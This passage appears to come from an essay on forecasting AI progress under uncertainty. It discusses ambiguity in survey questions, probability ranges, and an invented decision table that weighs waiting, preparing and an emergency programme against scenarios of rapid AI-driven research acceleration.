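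A forecast can be ambiguous even when it is given as a number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress. It reports the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by then. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. A commenter on the forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* also says that the baseline scenario probably assumed more progress than panelists would have predicted if asked another way.

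The two camps overlap more than the argument suggests. Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP paper with a group that includes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying superforecasters. Its questions are mostly about things that can be counted later, such as electricity use or driverless trips. Probabilities suit those questions well, as they do signposts such as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. There is much less basis for assigning probabilities to what happens after AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

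### Ranges and what they cost

A forecaster who thinks 30% is too precise can say "15 to 45%" instead, to show that they would not strongly defend any single number in the range. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for assessing AI risks that gives estimates in bands and requires assessors to write down their assumptions. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35 to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI in 2027.

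Giving an honest range has drawbacks. It can leave a decision unsettled. For example, if a policy is worthwhile only when the chance of a disaster exceeds 30%, a forecast of "15 to 45%" isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it. A range is also harder to score, because someone who says "5 to 95%" is hardly ever wrong, even though the forecast is rarely useful. Asking for a best single number alongside the range solves this problem, but it brings back the precision that the forecaster wanted to avoid.

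Evidence can also widen a range. If a forecaster starts at 10 to 40% and receives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 5, updating each end separately gives 36 to 77%, so the range grows from 30 points to 41. A forecaster who starts at 0 to 100% because "nobody knows" will stay there whatever evidence arrives, since no ordinary evidence can move a probability away from 0 or 100%.

### What humility implies

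People often draw conclusions about timing from "nobody knows" that don't follow from it. Sceptics conclude that there is no need to hurry, and worried people conclude that disaster could be months away and that everyone should act as if it were.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong makes a confident forecast less extreme, whichever way it leaned. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2045 or never. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the two figures would be 15% and 40%. Her forecast becomes 8% for the early dates (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15%) and 19% for the late ones, and the dates in between become less likely. If she had started at 60% for the early dates, the same correction would have lowered that figure to about 47%.

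80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also finds no group of forecasters especially reliable, so their forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon. thezvi applies the idea to plans, and thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it assumes that it will and has no fallback.

A forecaster can be humble without treating every view as equally likely. Equal weighting gives results that depend arbitrarily on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing the future into "by 2027" and "later" would give an early arrival a 50% chance, and splitting "later" into "2028 to 2035" and "after 2035" would cut that to 33% without any new evidence. Some views also fit the evidence better than others. The claim that language models stopped improving in 2024 conflicts with two years of measurements, and somebody who predicts superintelligence every year has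 a record of failed predictions.

### A small decision table

In this invented example, a government has to choose a policy for 2027. It can wait, prepare, or start an emergency programme at once, with strict limits on training new models. Preparing means paying for independent evaluators, training an emergency staff and drafting legal powers that it doesn't yet use. The table uses the four scenarios and the invented probabilities from earlier, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, progress holds at double its old pace, progress runs into a bottleneck, or companies or governments choose to slow it down.

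Each cell gives the total loss in invented points, including the loss from carrying out the policy. The regret, in brackets, is how much worse the policy does than the best choice for that scenario.

| Policy | Compounding (26%) | Double pace (24%) | Bottleneck (27%) | Brake (23%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (65) | 20 (5) | 0 (0) | 5 (0) | 32 | 65 |
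| Prepare | 55 (20) | 15 (0) | 10 (10) | 10 (5) | 23 | 20 |
| Emergency | 35 (0) | 30 (15) | 30 (30) | 30 (25) | 31 | 30 |

To choose by expected value, the government multiplies each policy's loss in each scenario by that scenario's probability, adds up the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the lowest total. Preparing has the lowest total, 23. To choose by smallest maximum regret, the government ignores the probabilities and picks the policy whose worst regret is lowest. This is also preparing, whose worst regret is 20.

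The two rules don't always give the same answer. If the chance of Compounding changes and the other scenarios keep their relative sizes, waiting has the lowest expected loss when Compounding is below about 7%, and the emergency programme has the lowest when it is above about 48%. Under the regret rule, preparing is the best choice in every case. A range of 15 to 40% is therefore precise enough for this decision, but a range of 30 to 60% isn't, because it crosses the 48% threshold. Under the expected-loss rule, a government that waits and says it has no view on probabilities is acting as if Compounding had less than about a 7% chance.

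The regret rule is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it can give a lot of weight to one bad outcome. If preparing left a loss of 70 instead of 55 under Compounding, its largest regret would rise to 35, and following the rule would mean choosing the emergency programme. Preparing would still have the lower expected loss, 27 to 31.

The regret rule's result can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose a total ban on AI development were added, with a loss of 15 under Compounding and 80 in the other scenarios. It would be a terrible choice by either rule. But because the ban would be the best option under Compounding, the largest regret for preparing would rise to 40, and the regret rule would switch to the emergency programme. Since both rules have weaknesses, a policy that does well under both is a safer choice than one that does well under only one.

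The losses are as debatable as the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they weigh security and innovation differently. The table also leaves out the policy's effect on which scenario occurs, although an emergency programme would surely make a slowdown more likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to describe how the outlook would change under different decisions.

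### What keeping options open is worth

Preparing lets the government change course later, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose a government with trained staff and draft powers could start the emergency programme in July 2027, cutting its loss under Compounding from 55 to 40. A government that had waited would not be ready in time.

The government decides to act if Claude leads at least half of Anthropic's research by the end of June. By the forecaster's earlier estimates, there is about a 20% chance that this happens and Compounding is true, and a 12% chance that it happens in one of the other scenarios. Correct alarms save 2.9 points on average. If the government couldn't stop the programme after a false alarm and lost 20 points, false alarms would lose it 2.4 points on average, and the option would be worth only 0.5. If it could cancel within weeks and lose just 5 points, the option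 would be worth 2.3, about a tenth of the expected loss, so most of the value comes from being able to reverse the decision with little loss.

Many of the measures Chan and colleagues propose are options of this kind. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, and governments to write emergency plans and develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They argue that officials must prepare these measures before an intelligence explosion begins, because normal policymaking would be too slow afterwards. They also warn that a badly designed power to pause research could let a government slow every company except its favourite, so creating such an option carries a risk even if it is never used as intended.

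Some decisions can wait for better evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear. But if a safeguard takes years to build, waiting for evidence that it is needed may leave too little time to build it.

### A model forecast statement

A forecaster can state most of this in a few sentences. The example below, dated 30 November 2026, uses the same invented probabilities. Its range for the milestone implies a roughly 11 to 41% chance of Compounding, so preparing has the lowest expected loss across that range.

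There is about a 30% chance (range 20 to 40%) that by the end of 2027 a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This estimate rests mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and it allows for OpenAI's report of a much smaller speedup and for a possible deliberate slowdown. Statements by laboratory staff added only about five points, because many of them describe the same models and repeat the same evidence. Nobody knows whether automated research would keep speeding itself up or run short of computing power, and outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. If Anthropic reports that Claude leads at least half of its AI research by 30 June 2027, the estimate will rise to about 55%, and it will fall to about 18% if Anthropic reports a smaller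 share.
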